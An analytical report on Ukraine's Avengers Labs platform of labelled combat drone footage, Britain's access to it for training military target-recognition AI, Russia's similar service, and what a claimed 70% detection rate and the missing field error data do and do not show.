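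Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform has a labelled set of 5 million frames, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system, and show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. More than 30 Ukrainian companies train models on the platform, and three products built with it are in use on the battlefield, according to ministry figures in LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). More than 100 companies use a second Ukrainian service, Brave1 Dataroom, according to the title of the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

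Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 for access to Ukrainian battlefield data to train AI. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, notes that Ukraine had announced a similar partnership with Germany in April. But the British deal is the first to admit a foreign country to the training platform itself, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

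The UK Ministry of Defence invites proposals from companies and will admit up to 12, according to *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. Target recognition is one of the four areas it lists. Janes (2026) quotes a defence source as saying that Britain is considering the Ukraine data "for decision support and target identification functions". The first pilot projects are less closely related to target identification. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding bases and another concerns low-power chips, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*.

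The British companies will work inside a secure system and cannot download the images. Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the release of footage to protect its troops. LB.ua reports that participants will have no direct access to the data. If that means they cannot look at individual frames, they will find it hard to discover why a model fails. Mital's group, for example, had to examine images to trace its detector's confusions.

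The British ministry counts "over 6 million detections of objects", which may describe the same 5 million frames, since a frame can show several objects. Neither number is a count of different vehicles. For example, if a drone kept a tank in view for 20 seconds and labellers marked five frames from each second, that one sighting would produce 100 detections. At that hypothetical rate, 6 million detections would come from 60,000 sightings, some of them of the same tank on different days. The collection would still be far more varied than the single clean 3D model from which many simulations start.

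Even a large store of video has to be labeled before it can be used as training data. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence will train models on 500,000 hours of footage. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to watch it all once.

### What the demand for real footage implies about simulation

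The interest in Ukraine's data fits the laboratory finding that simulated images add less as more real ones become available. A company with thousands of labelled frames of a T-72 has little reason to simulate more, unless the real frames lack a condition it needs.

The demand comes from the scarcity of footage as well as the work of labelling it. In the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, a drone pilot who helped to enter images of battlefield items for an experiment with drone swarms calls it "a mammoth task". The work is tedious, but at an assumed 30 seconds per frame, 50 people could label 5 million frames in roughly five months, or about 42,000 hours of work in total. The Ukrainian ministry calls a dataset of this scale and quality "virtually impossible for private companies to build". It is probably right, although it also has an interest in promoting the platform.

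Governments want the footage for reasons besides training models. The British ministry also mentions evaluating them. Checking a simulation requires real images, and combat footage would be the most relevant available. Britain also gains a closer industrial partnership, and Ukraine wants to keep its allies' interest and funding. The demand for this footage therefore shows that real images are valuable, but not how much worse simulated ones are.

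The platform would allow a direct comparison of simulated and real training data. A company could train one detector on simulated vehicles and another on the Ukrainian frames, then test both on unseen frames from later flights. Publishing the two scores would reveal little about tactics or positions.

### What a 70% detection rate leaves out

The Ukrainian ministry's most specific performance claim is that software trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and night. The software processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Because it learned from real footage, its detection rate is not evidence for or against synthetic training. The 70% figure is hard to interpret, but it is one of the few that any force has published about recognition software in combat.

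The figure appears to be a recall, and its meaning depends on how the ministry counted the targets. Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear in the videos and human reviewers notice 800 of them. If the software finds 560 of those 800, its measured recall is 70%. If it also finds 40 of the 200 that the reviewers overlooked, its true recall is 60%. Reviewers most often overlook well-hidden vehicles, which may matter most to the troops nearby.

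The ministry gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose the software finds 50,000 real vehicles a month in 100,000 streams. If it raised one false alarm per stream, two thirds of its alerts would be wrong. If it raised one per ten streams, a sixth would be wrong. An operator would probably stop trusting the software at the first rate and might rely heavily on it at the second, yet its recall could be 70% in both cases.

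The ministry's earlier *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* reports how many enemy vehicles and pieces of equipment the software detects in video from drones and fixed cameras. This figure has the same limitation. It rises when more drones fly, even if the software gets no better, and it may include the same vehicle several times.

### Russia's platform

Russia has a comparable service, according to its defence ministry. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (12 October 2026) reports that developers of unmanned systems can use it to train neural networks on processed video from first-person-view drones, other multirotor drones and fixed-wing aircraft. Deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin said that more than 40 organisations use the service, and that their work includes putting the networks into their own combat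 drones.

Sputnik is a state outlet repeating a ministry statement. The service plausibly exists, because Russian forces also film much of what their drones do, but the ministry is the only source for the number of users. The statement doesn't include the number of images or any accuracy figures, and "processed" could mean anything from trimmed to fully labelled.

### What combat footage cannot cover

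The Ukrainian images show the equipment that Russia has sent to Ukraine, in Ukrainian terrain, mostly seen from drones. A British force in the Arctic or a US force in the Pacific would operate on different terrain and might face Chinese vehicles that no Ukrainian drone has filmed. The British ministry requires proposals to suit both countries' needs, and its possible tasks for drone swarms include hunting submarines in the North Atlantic, which footage of tanks will not help with.

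The database also covers few types of sensor. The British government describes it as imagery and video from daylight and thermal cameras. Radar developers, and navies looking for mines by sonar, would still have little besides simulation and the small public datasets.

Within Ukraine, the set contains only what operators chose to film, and its labels cover only what labellers noticed. A howitzer that nobody noticed under a net is either missing from the set or present without a label, and in the second case the model learns to treat it as background. Simulated images don't have this fault because the program records where it placed the howitzer, even when the net hides most of it. A detector could therefore benefit from simulated hidden vehicles even with millions of real frames.

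Because of the delay before release, a new kind of roof cage can appear at the front before any labelled frame of it reaches a company. The ministries do not say how long the delay is. A developer who has seen one picture of the cage can add it to a 3D model and render training images straight away. These images will be crude, and nobody has published a test of how much such a quick update helps.

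Mixing real and simulated images could also lead a model to classify vehicles by how realistic the image looks. If a British company trained a model on real Ukrainian frames of Russian vehicles and simulated images of Chinese ones, the model might label a real Chinese tank as Russian.

Combat footage is also better for teaching a model what to attack than what to leave alone. The ministries' published lists of objects include neither civilian nor friendly vehicles. These vehicles probably appear in many frames, and a detector can learn to ignore them as background, but counting its mistakes on them requires labels. LB.ua's list includes "Russian tanks", and if the labels record the side rather than the type, they will be unreliable wherever both armies use the same type of tank.

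### Targeting errors and the missing field data

None of the public documents described here attributes a targeting error to synthetic training images. This is weak evidence that no such error has happened, because most of the documents announce a contract, a partnership or a trial, and failures are unlikely to appear in announcements.

There may also have been few opportunities for such errors. The US Army had not fielded its drone recognition software by August 2025, and Ukraine promotes its products as trained on real footage. Companies may have added simulated images to that footage without saying so.

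If such errors occur, they would rarely become public. A tank that the software misses leaves no record unless someone later finds it in the video. A false alarm that an operator rejects delays the operator by a few seconds. If the operator accepts it and a strike hits a tractor, an inquiry has to consider several possible causes, such as poor intelligence, a bad video link, a hurried decision or a wrong label from the software. Armed forces often keep such inquiries secret.

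To trace a wrong label to synthetic data, investigators would need the image the drone recorded, the version of the model it carried and the full list of training images. They would then have to retrain the model without the synthetic images, preferably several times because training runs on the same data can differ, and see whether it still made the mistake. If the training set contained no tractors at all, the cause would be an omission that can also occur in a set of real images.

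The lack of public reports of errors caused by synthetic training is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Suppose each error had a 2% chance of becoming public with its cause identified. After 20 errors, the chance that none had become public would be 0.98^20, or about 67%. Published field error rates would be far more informative. A force could calculate them from video it already stores by having people check a random sample, including stretches in which the software reported nothing.
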